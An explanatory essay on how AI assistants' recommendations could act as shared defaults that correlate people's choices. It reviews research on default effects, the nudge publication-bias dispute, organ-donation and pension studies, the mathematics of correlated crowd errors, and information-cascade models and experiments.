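# How AI Assistants' Suggested Defaults Shape Collective Human Decisions

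## Suggested defaults and why groups need independent judgments

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and people use them for facts, help with work, and advice on what to choose. Suppose that in one month 1,000 people ask the same assistant which phone to buy for under $400. The assistant names phone A first and lists a few alternatives below it. Without the assistant, 300 of the 1,000 would have bought phone A. After reading its answer, 550 do. The numbers are invented, but the situation is ordinary. The Decoder's *ChatGPT search hits a billion weekly queries* describes a shopping module that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's search function.

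A *default* is the option a person ends up with if they do nothing. In December 2026, for example, OpenAI widened access to "dots", assistants that take on continuing tasks for a user. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots are on by default for companies with an Enterprise plan. Phone A is only a *suggested default*, an option that an assistant names first or recommends. The user can accept it with little effort, but someone who ignores the answer doesn't end up with the phone. Under *delegation*, the assistant makes and carries out the choice unless the user steps in. The only difference between a suggested default and delegation can be a single click. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its owner bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve". If the dot didn't need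 that approval, this would be delegation.

The *follow rate* is the share of people whose final choice is the suggested option, here 55%. The *effect of the suggestion* is the follow rate minus the share who would have chosen that option without the suggestion, here 55 minus 30, or 25 percentage points. Treating the follow rate as the effect would more than double the assistant's apparent influence in this case. This error grows as the advice improves, because good advice often matches what people would have chosen anyway.

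Some of the 1,000 buyers have a *private signal*, which is something one person knows or perceives about the right choice that others cannot see. For example, one buyer has a sister whose phone A died after a year. If the buyer avoids phone A for that reason, the sales figures change slightly, and others can learn from them. If the buyer takes the suggestion anyway, the sales figures don't reflect what the buyer knows. *Herding* means many people making the same choice because they are influenced by one another or by a common source. By that definition, the 250 extra buyers of phone A are herding, although none of them has met or watched another.

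### Seeing others, sharing advice, facing the same facts

People can end up with the same phone because they see each other's choices. A buyer notices which phones colleagues carry, or sorts a shop's page by sales, and takes popularity as a sign of quality. If enough buyers do this, they can start an *information cascade*, a run of identical choices in which each person sensibly ignores their own information about quality, so later choices add no information.

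People can also make the same choice because they receive the same advice. This can happen even when they can't see what others chose, so the first person to ask is as exposed to the influence as the thousandth. If the answer changes, for instance after a model update, everyone who asks from then on gets the new one.

People can choose the same option without herding, because they face the same facts. If phone A has the longest battery life and the lowest price, a few hundred people will find that out separately and buy it.

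Sales figures alone cannot distinguish these cases. Doing so requires comparing what people bought with what they would have bought without the assistant's answer, or without the sales ranking. The causes can also mix, because an assistant may draw on reviews and bestseller lists. In that case, people who follow its advice are also indirectly influenced by other people's visible choices.

For a group, it matters whether people make the same mistakes. *Independence* means that knowing one person's error does not help you predict another's. Independent people can still make the same choice. If 300 buyers pick the better phone because it is better, they have no error in common. Independence can also fail without an AI assistant. A false battery figure on the maker's specification sheet will mislead even careful buyers in the same way. *Error correlation* measures how far two judges tend to be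 wrong on the same questions in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

### What averaging removes

The *wisdom of crowds* is the finding that the average or majority of many independent judgments is usually better than a typical single one. Suppose the 1,000 buyers each independently estimate how many months phone A will last. Some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel in the average.

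To see how far, let each of n judges make an error with variance s² (the average squared size of the error, if errors centre on zero), and let every pair of judges have error correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms of size s², one per judge, and n(n − 1) terms of size r·s², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s² (1/n + (1 − 1/n) r)

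If r = 0, the variance is s²/n, which shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows, but if r is above zero, the variance stays above r·s² no matter how many people join.

Suppose each person's typical error s is 10 months, so the variance s² is 100, and the correlation r between people's errors is 0.2. That correlation could arise if 20 of the 100 units of variance came from something everyone shares, such as the same advice, and the other 80 were particular to each person. Averaging over 1,000 people reduces the individual part to 80/1,000 = 0.08 but leaves the shared 20 unchanged. The total is 20.08, which gives the average a typical error of about 4.5 months. If people's errors were independent, the average of 1,000 people would typically miss by about 0.3 months, and the average of five people by about 4.5.

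So 1,000 people with r = 0.2 are equivalent to about five independent ones. In general, n people are equivalent to m = n / (1 + (n − 1) r) independent judges, which follows from setting the formula equal to s²/m and solving for m. The value of m never exceeds 1/r.

| People in the group | Worth, at r = 0.01 | Worth, at r = 0.2 | Worth, at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
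| 1,000 | 91 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The column for r = 0.01 is perhaps more surprising. Even a correlation that would be hard to detect between any two people makes a million people's judgments equivalent to about a hundred independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. Recent work on panels of language models that grade or label texts uses the same expression for the equivalent number of independent sources. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine models and found that the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine models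 were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

A group in this state cannot easily recognise it. In the phone example, the 1,000 estimates differ only in their personal parts, which have a variance of 80. An analyst who assumed the estimates were independent would calculate a typical error of about 0.3 months for the average, when the real figure is 4.5 months. The title of another paper on model panels, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), describes this problem.

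The formula also omits any bias that everyone shares on every question, because it counts only errors that vary from question to question. If an assistant always overrates one manufacturer's phones and its users adopt that bias, averaging their judgments does not reduce it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes the same distinction for a committee judging a candidate, where averaging removes random noise but leaves the error common to all members unchanged. When members' biases differ but correlate at 0.9, twelve evaluators reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their noise falls to 0.29 of one member's, so the committee becomes more confident without becoming much less biased.

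Even when judgments are correlated, the average of a group's estimates is at least as accurate, measured by average squared error, as the estimate of a member picked at random, and the two are equally accurate at r = 1. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) makes this comparison formally for judges who may be biased and correlated. Correlation reduces the accuracy gained by adding people, but the group's error also depends on s². Good advice lowers s² because each person errs less, and raises r because people err together. The net effect depends on how much weight people give the shared adviser relative to their own knowledge.

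### Votes and purchases

Many group decisions count votes or purchases rather than taking an average, and for these the figure of five can mislead. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) works through a simple case in which everyone copies one common answer with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. If copying happens on a fifth of questions and each person is right 60% of the time either way, any two people's answers have a correlation of 0.2, as before. The majority is right 60% of the time on the copied questions, but a majority of 1,000 people is almost always right on the others. Overall, the group gets 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1, or 92%, right, compared with 68% for five independent voters.

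That loss is much milder than the formula for averages suggests, but it depends on the copying being all or nothing. A different pattern with the same correlation gives a different answer. On the remaining 8% of questions, however, all 1,000 people are wrong, which practically never happens among independent voters.

Each individual in this example is right exactly as often as before, so a buyer who cares only about having a decent phone loses nothing by sharing an adviser with 999 others. But sharing an adviser harms people who treat the group's verdict as evidence, whether they see it in a star rating, a bestseller list, a market price or an election result. It also does harm when a thousand simultaneous failures cause more damage than the same failures scattered over time. People who disagree about whether shared advice is dangerous may agree about every individual choice and differ on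 how much these two harms matter.

### How many people ask

The best recent US figures come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American survey organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 49% said they use AI chatbots, compared with 33% in August 2024. The rise is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because Pew changed the question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. About a quarter of adults use one daily. Among all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 20% for diet and fitness, and the last two groups no doubt overlap.

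Chatbot use is concentrated. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* reports that 44% of U.S. adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Most people who use any chatbot therefore use ChatGPT, alone or among others. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide.

Many people also see AI answers without using a chatbot, because search engines now show a generated summary above the links. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults saw these summaries at least sometimes in August 2026. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, which may mean that there are more summaries, that people notice them more, or both. Fewer people read them. In the February survey, 60%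 said they ever did.

Reach varies a great deal by subject, however. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get information about the election. Roughly seven in ten adults who do not use chatbots told Gottfried and colleagues that they were unlikely to start within a year.

The averaging formula also works with the average correlation over all pairs of people. If only some of a group consult the assistant, only pairs in which both do so share its errors. Suppose that users of one assistant have an error correlation of 0.2 with each other and that everyone else is independent. If 44% of a very large group consult it, about 19% of pairs are pairs of users, the average correlation is about 0.04, and the group's average is about as accurate as that of 26 independent people. If 8%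 consult it, the equivalent is nearly 800 independent people. These figures are illustrations, since the 44% who use ChatGPT do not ask it about everything, and 0.2 is an assumed figure. Still, the average correlation grows with the square of the share who ask, so doubling that share roughly quadruples it.

### An older literature

Most of the research behind these ideas is not about AI. Work on defaults developed around pension contributions and organ-donor registers, and work on herding developed around restaurants and stock markets. The averaging results concern judges of any kind, human or machine.

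These findings may not all transfer to AI assistants. A pension default takes effect by itself, while a suggested phone still has to be bought. Cascade theory assumes that people can see what others chose, but conversations with a chatbot are private. Unlike a printed form, an assistant can also give different people different answers, which lowers r. However, assistants could have a wider influence than pension defaults because they advise a billion people a week on almost any subject. Whether the older findings hold for AI assistants has to be checked in steps, starting with how one suggestion affects one person, and only then moving to how similar the suggestions are and how the group behaves.

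## Why people keep the default option

An American company can ask new employees to fill in a form if they want to join its retirement plan, or it can enrol them all and ask them to fill in a form if they want to leave. Employees have the same options either way, yet far more of them end up in the plan when the company enrols them. If people knew what they wanted and acted on it, the default would hardly matter.

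### Ease, endorsement and endowment

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, work with three explanations: ease, endorsement and endowment. They can operate together.

*Ease* means that keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. Some of that effort is physical. Chile, for example, first let people leave the organ-donor register by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. The effort can also be mental. People who see an option already selected may check only whether it is good enough, without comparing it with the others.

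*Endorsement* means that people take the default as advice from whoever set it. A government that registers everyone as an organ donor seems to be telling citizens that donating is right. The effect therefore depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults influenced people less when they distrusted the person who designed the choice.

*Endowment* means that people treat the default as something they already have. Giving it up then feels like a loss, and people generally weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. In one experiment, merely calling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive. Endowment should be stronger when a default has been in place for some time, or when people have little experience with the subject.

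An assistant's suggestion can clearly trigger endorsement, because it recommends phone A openly, while a ticked box only hints at advice. Ease plays a smaller part, since buying the phone still takes physical effort, but a buyer can settle for phone A without comparing it with the others. Spoken answers may strengthen this effect, since a listener can't glance back over a list. Endowment is probably weak at first, because a recommendation doesn't give anyone ownership of the phone. It could grow if people build on a suggestion, for example by spending a week adjusting a travel plan that an assistant drafted around one hotel. When people delegate the action to an assistant, accepting its choice also saves physical effort, because they have to step in to stop it.

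### How far defaults move people

In a well-known experiment published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and to choose whether to be organ donors. Some were told that the state's default was not to be a donor, some that it was to be one, and the rest chose with no default. Participants could switch with a mouse click, so physical effort can't explain much of the difference between the groups.

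Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Defaults versus framing*, with a much larger sample and a preregistered analysis plan.

| Share agreeing to be a donor | Default: not a donor | No default | Default: donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Goldstein, 161 people | 42% | 79% | 82% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, 1,446 people | 62.5% | 69.7% | 73.5% |

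The default effect survived, but the gap between the two defaults fell from 40 percentage points to 11.

Researchers usually measure a default effect as the gap between two opposite defaults, but the effect of an AI assistant's suggestion is better measured against making no suggestion. Measured that way, making people organ donors by default added 3 percentage points in the original experiment and about 4 in the replication, and chance could easily produce a 4-point difference in groups of this size. Most of the original 40-point gap came from the non-donor default, which discouraged people from doing something that most of them were willing to do.

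Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated a 2002 experiment in which people chose whether to receive notices about health surveys. This time there was no overall default effect, as about 61% agreed whether they had to opt in or opt out. The wording of the question mattered far more, with 92% agreeing when it was positive and 29% when it was negative. The original experiment had only about 39 people in each group, few enough for a large effect to appear by chance.

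The classic study of defaults in retirement saving, by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), compared employees who joined a large American company before and after it began to enrol new staff automatically. According to Jachimowicz and colleagues, employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was the default. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) report in *Smaller than We Thought?* that this line of research found large increases in the share of employees who contribute but only modest increases in average contribution rates.

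Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared opt-out defaults with opt-in ones. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), meaning that the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, on the scale they used, that is roughly the difference between one third and two thirds of people choosing an option. In the 38 datasets with such choices, the average difference was about 27 percentage points.

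The 58 results varied widely. Forty-six showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed a clear negative one. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Someone who sets a new default therefore can't be sure of a 27-point increase, or of any increase.

To find out why the results differed, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each study's design would trigger ease, endorsement and endowment. Each extra point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with an effect 0.32 larger. When endowment was present, the effect was 0.31 larger, though this result weakened under a different statistical method. Ease made no measurable difference, but unlike Chile, the experiments rarely varied how hard it was to switch, so ease may still matter. The ratings are also outsiders' guesses at what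 participants thought. Even with these ratings and the studies' other features taken into account, about 92% of the remaining variation came from real differences between studies.

Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices. If this pattern holds for suggestions, an assistant's advice should influence shopping more than environmental choices such as buying green electricity. Endorsement, which assistants trigger most directly, is one of the two explanations that received some support, and this makes the comparison with AI more plausible.

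### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are a kind of *nudge*, as are reminders and rearranged menus. A nudge changes how options are presented without banning any of them or changing their prices much. In January 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and estimated an average effect size of d = 0.43. Critics soon reanalysed the same data and disputed the estimate.

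If researchers publish the nudges that worked but not the ones that failed, this publication bias will make the published average effect too high. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so when only significant results appear in print, small studies report bigger effects than large ones. Published effects may also stop abruptly near zero because the failures are missing. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found such a cut-off in four of six subject areas. They also estimated that 63% of effects lay below the overall average, which a small number of very large effects had pulled upwards.

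Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, tried to correct for unpublished results. Their method fits many models of how results get published and gives more weight to those that predict the data better. The correction reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04, and the effect of nudges that supply information to zero.

"No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", by Maier and colleagues, is much less decisive about defaults than its title suggests. Mertens and colleagues had put defaults in a category they called "structure". The corrected average effect for that category was 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and the data were about equally compatible with an effect and with none. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.23 and the evidence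 favored an effect by about three to one.

Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, rejected both the original average and the corrected one. They looked at the largest and smallest effects in two categories. The largest effect on food choices (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria that served 50% larger pasta portions, after which customers ate more pasta. The smallest (d = −0.24) came from an online experiment that moved vegetarian dishes to a separate part of a menu. Averaging these two numbers doesn't answer any question about food. They also found an average of zero implausible, since other nudges would have to backfire enough to cancel the large effects of defaults. And they suggested that publication bias can also make effects look too small, because researchers may not bother to test a default whose effect seems obvious.

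The last point is plausible, but it doesn't make the published figures for defaults reliable, since some were much smaller in the replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues.

A later reanalysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, examines why the corrected average came out near zero. About 91% of the published effects are positive. The correcting models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, and centring that curve near zero implies that many negative effects went unpublished. The same data would also arise if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones, and few failures went unpublished. The data alone can't show which explanation is right.

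The reanalysis estimates an average of d = 0.37 (interval 0.14 to 0.60) among positive results only, allowing for some missing ones. It predicts that exact repetitions of the significant positive studies would succeed about 72% of the time. This is good evidence that some nudges work, but 0.37 can't be used as the effect of a typical nudge, because the estimate excludes negative results by design. If true effects were spread symmetrically around zero, with the standard deviation of 0.5 that one of the correcting models implies, the positive half would still average about 0.4.

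More recent work on climate-related behaviour is similarly mixed. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected 144 estimates from 91 studies for bias and found strong evidence for an average effect of zero. But only 11 of the estimates concerned nudges in the narrow sense, and the evidence on those was inconclusive. The overall result also depended on models that treat large effects in small studies as bias. Without those models, the evidence favoured neither an effect nor its absence.

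The evidence for defaults has held up better in this dispute than the evidence for most nudges. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, although they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary so much. The large replication also confirmed the organ-donor effect in an experiment. It is reasonable to conclude that defaults change choices, but that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting and the famous early estimates are too high for most settings.

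### Retirement saving after the first year

The studies so far mostly measure a choice once, soon after people encounter the default. Choi and colleagues examined how much of the effect remains years later, at nine American firms that changed their retirement plans between 2005 and 2011. Some firms began to enrol staff automatically, some began to raise each employee's contribution automatically over time, and some did both. The changes applied only to new staff, so Choi and colleagues could compare 62,430 employees who joined in the year after a change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

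The earlier method, which extrapolates from first-year contributions, gives an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income across the nine firms. The full calculation gives 0.6%, which on a salary of $50,000 is $300 a year instead of $1,300. The four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment also averaged 0.6%.

The effect faded for four reasons. Employees the company had not enrolled gradually caught up by joining and raising their contributions. Many employees refused the automatic increases. Many left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. Employees who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts. The last two reasons have to do with how American retirement accounts work and have no obvious equivalent for someone who takes an AI assistant's advice.

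In 21 retirement plans that automatically raised contributions each year, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Earlier studies put acceptance at about 85%, but mostly measured it before the first increase was due. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance stayed at about 60% for three years, and Choi and colleagues suspect that the date of the increase was less noticeable there. In Britain, the minimum default contribution rose from 2% to 8% of income without significantly more people opting out. But the employer's share rose as well, so people who left the scheme gave up more money.

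The catching-up is easy to overlook because it happens among people who never had the default. A researcher who followed only the automatically enrolled employees would see most of them still saving and conclude that the default's effect had lasted, even though many would have been saving by then without it. Choi and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 46 plans in which, after the first year, automatic enrolment stopped adding to the total contributions of employees who stayed with their firm. Similarly, the follow rate of a suggestion may stay high for years while its effect shrinks towards zero.

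### Organ donation after the law changes

In 2003, Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in their data, about 98% of people counted as consenting in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in ones. In an opt-out country, "consenting" means only that someone has not objected. The number of actual donors differed far less, by about 16% after Johnson and Goldstein allowed for differences such as health infrastructure and education.

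In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) reviewed studies of opt-out organ donation laws and took a fairly favourable view of them. Five comparisons between countries, adjusted for health spending, found deceased donation rates 13% to 43% higher under opt-out laws, while another found a difference that chance could explain. But countries with opt-out laws may differ in other ways, such as the number of trained transplant staff. Studies of single countries before and after a change in the law gave conflicting results. Donation more than doubled at one Austrian transplant centre but fell by 29% in Chile.

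Dallacker and colleagues followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales over time, accounting for an existing rise in organ donation of about 2.7% a year. They found no immediate or gradual increase from the switch to opt-out, and strong statistical evidence against an effect. However, they could analyse only five of the 39 opt-out countries, mostly because the others lacked data from before the change.

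Other researchers have reached different conclusions from overlapping data. *Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* compares each country that switched to opt-out with a mix of countries that kept their law, weighted to resemble it before the change. By that method, donation rose substantially in Argentina and Wales. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* covers countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 and finds an average rise in deceased donors that is not statistically significant.

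Enforcement may explain part of the disagreement. Chan, Gupta and Xu (2026) assembled data on 94 countries for *Opt In?* and found that opt-out laws were associated with more organ donation only where authorities enforced them strictly and families had little power to refuse. Weak versions of the law were associated with little change in donation, or even a decrease.

One model of organ donation is based on what families can infer from a person's donor status. When someone dies, the family often decides whether to donate, and it tries to work out what the person wanted. Joining a register takes some effort, so the family can rely on it as evidence that the person wanted to donate. Someone who never opted out may have wanted to donate or may never have thought about it. An opt-out default therefore gives more people donor status, but makes that status weaker evidence of what they wanted.

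Recent figures fit this account. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of people in England have registered as donors and 4% have registered a refusal, so more than half have kept the default. When people who kept the default die, their families refuse donation in more than half of cases. Family consent overall fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the number of donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. The opt-out law may not have caused these falls, since the pandemic began in the same months and public satisfaction with the health service dropped sharply afterwards. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law probably did not cause the fall in consent.

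The Netherlands asked every adult to record a decision about organ donation and registered those who didn't answer as having "no objection". Only 24% of people now have that default status. Another 34% have said yes, 31% have said no, and 11% have left the decision to relatives or a chosen person. Families refuse donation in more than half of the cases where the dead person was registered as having no objection. Consent across all potential donors is still about 35%, as it was before the law, although the number of donors rose modestly. Steffel and colleagues report that many registered donors switched to non-donor when the country adopted the law. Some people may push back against a default they see as an imposition.

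### Where suggestions should matter most

Based on this evidence, a suggested default should have its strongest effect on people who trust the source and have no firm preference. Experiments directly support the role of trust, but the role of preferences is more conjectural. Jachimowicz and colleagues propose that defaults work better for purchases than for environmental choices because people care less about purchases, but they had no data on how strongly participants felt. If they are right, a buyer who wants any decent phone under $400 should be much easier to influence than the buyer whose sister's phone A died after a year.

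The effect of a default should fade when people return to the choice with new information or a reason to think again, as employees do when their pension contribution is about to rise. Someone who plans meals every week has many more chances to do this than someone who buys a phone and keeps it for years. But while an employee can reconsider a pension contribution by looking at a payslip, someone who reconsiders a meal plan by asking the same assistant may get the same advice again. The suggestion's influence could then last longer than the pension evidence implies.

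The people who follow the default most readily may also have the least information of their own. The group can still lose a lot of information when they follow it, because a thousand buyers' vague impressions that phone A feels flimsy can be very informative when combined, if they are independent.

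## Information cascades: how sensible people copy an error

When people choose one after another and see what earlier people chose, the group can lose the information in its members' vague impressions, even without a recommendation or a default. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), the economist Abhijit Banerjee showed that this can happen to rational people who care only about choosing well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently reached the same conclusion and named the effect in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

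In Banerjee's best-known example, 100 diners choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and all start out thinking that restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be better. Each also gets a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's tip for B and the first diner's choice of A cancel out, so the second diner follows the slight initial preference and also goes to A. The third diner realises that the second would have chosen A with either tip, so learns nothing from that choice and reasons the same way, as does everyone after. All 100 eat at A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

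### A queue of phone buyers

The version by Bikhchandani and colleagues is easier to calculate with. Suppose one of two phones, A or B, is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Each buyer tries both in a shop and gets a private signal that points to the better phone two times in three. Given which phone is better, the signals are independent. People buy one at a time, and each sees which phones earlier buyers chose but not why. Buyers who find the evidence evenly balanced follow their own signal.

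A signal for A is twice as likely when A is better (2/3) as when it isn't (1/3), so it doubles the odds in favour of A. A signal for B halves them.

Maya chooses first. Her signal favours A, so she buys A, and everyone behind her can infer her signal. Omar chooses next. If his signal also favours A, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A and he buys A. If it favours B, the two signals cancel and he follows his own, buying B. Either way, his purchase reveals his signal.

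Suppose he buys A. Lena now faces odds of 4 to 1 for A before she considers her own signal. Even if it favours B, the odds only fall to 2 to 1 for A, so she buys A whatever her signal. Tom, who is next, sees three purchases of A but knows that Lena's carries no information, so his odds are also 4 to 1 before he considers his own signal. He and everyone after him therefore buy A whatever their signals, a pattern called an information cascade.

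If Maya and Omar buy different phones, their signals cancel and Lena chooses as if she were first in the queue. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one phone has two more buyers than the other.

### Wrong one time in five

The first two signals are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, and the process starts again. A cascade on the better phone is therefore four times as likely as a cascade on the worse one, so one cascade in five is wrong.

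| Buyers so far | No cascade yet | Cascade on the better phone | Cascade on the worse phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 64.2% | 16.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 78.6% | 19.7% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

The last row would be the same for a thousand buyers or a million. On average, only 3.6 people use their own signals before a cascade starts, and everyone after them ignores theirs. If 101 people chose without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. A cascade of any length is only about as reliable as the majority of five independent buyers, which is wrong 21% of the time.

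The buyers' signals are independent, so shared errors aren't the cause here. The group would know almost for certain which phone was better if it could see all the signals.

The one-in-five figure depends on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. If they toss a coin, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assume, Omar might buy A despite a signal for B. Two purchases of A are then weaker evidence, and the cascade is wrong two times in seven. The figure also depends on how accurate the signals are. If people follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced, cascades are wrong 39% of the time when signals are right five times in nine, and 10% when signals are right three times in four. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to an AI system that sets how accurate each person's signal is.

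Each buyer in the queue is acting sensibly by copying, because a buyer in a cascade is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who relies on their own signal. But later buyers lose out, because they learn nothing from a copied choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that hiding early choices for a while can therefore be better for the group. If the first 101 buyers couldn't see each other's purchases, each would be right 67% of the time, but everyone after them would almost always get the better phone.

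### What breaks a cascade

Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish cascades from other causes of uniform behaviour, such as punishment for being different, a taste for conformity, or the advantage of using the same product as everyone else. Those pressures usually grow as more people join, but a cascade gets no stronger. The millionth buyer of phone A is no more confident than Lena was, because the earlier purchases still provide only two signals' worth of evidence.

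A small amount of public evidence can therefore break the cascade. Suppose a magazine tests both phones, with a method no more reliable than one buyer's impression, and prefers B. The odds for A fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If the next buyer's own signal favours B, the evidence is balanced and that buyer chooses B, so purchases again reveal buyers' own signals. The cascade on A can resume, though, since one more buyer with a signal for A brings the odds back to 4:1.

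Cascades are more likely to settle on the better option when public evidence arrives repeatedly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for queues of 1,000 people whose private signals are each right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, 81% of queues end in a cascade on the better option. An average of one public signal per queue, as accurate as one person's private signal, raises the figure to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

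However, weak public evidence that arrives before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it can make the first choices less informative to those who come later. In Banerjee's example, the slight initial preference for restaurant A has this effect. Without it, the second diner would have found the evidence balanced and could have gone to B.

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real case of reversal among 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. A new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers using it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The example fits the idea of a shallow consensus, but it isn't a clean test, because the villagers had eaten the corn, which is much stronger evidence than watching a neighbour plant it.

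A better-informed newcomer can also break a cascade. In the phone example, someone whose signal is right more than 80% of the time should trust it over any number of earlier purchases. Groups therefore tend to learn more when the best-informed people choose late. Bikhchandani and colleagues doubt that this order often arises by itself, because people who know a lot have the least to gain from waiting.

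The people behind Maya can do better if her signal is slightly less accurate than theirs instead of slightly more accurate. If her signal is right 70% of the time and everyone else's 67%, Omar should copy her whatever his signal is, and so should everyone after him. The whole queue is then right 70% of the time. If Maya's signal is right only 65% of the time, Omar uses his own, the people after him learn more, and the cascade that eventually forms is right about 76% of the time.

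Cascades also depend on choices being coarse. Lena buys phone A whether the odds in its favour are 8 to 1 or 2 to 1, so Tom can't infer her signal from her purchase. If she had to state her confidence, she would say 89% in the first case and 67% in the second, and Tom could tell which signal she had. With a fine enough range of choices, people's behaviour generally converges on the right one. Banerjee's model is an exception. It offers a continuous range of options, but only one of them pays anything, so a near miss earns nothing and people have no reason to adjust their choices slightly.

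Finally, people can share their reasons. If each buyer could see all the earlier signals, choices would be the same as before up to the point where a cascade would have started. After that, signals against phone A would keep adding up in public, even from people who bought it anyway, and a long enough run of them would change the next buyer's mind. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites research on transplants in which patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. An earlier patient may have refused for personal reasons, and a later patient who knew those reasons could judge whether they applied to their own case.

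### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first laboratory test of information cascades in 1997. They used two urns, one with two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other with one "a" and two "b", and picked one of the urns at random. Participants took turns privately drawing a ball from it, putting the ball back, and announcing a guess about which urn it was. They could hear earlier guesses but not see earlier draws. A draw pointed to the correct urn two times in three, as in the phone example. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, and some of them were on the wrong urn.

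Those queues were only six people long. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, used queues of 20 and 40 students, and the cascades mostly broke. In theory, nearly every queue should have settled into one cascade and stayed there, but a cascade formed and lasted to the end in only 17 of 206 queues of 20 and 8 of 116 queues of 40. When draws were right two times in three, cascades in the longer queues lasted about 8 choices on average, against a predicted 37. A typical queue of 40 had almost four cascades.

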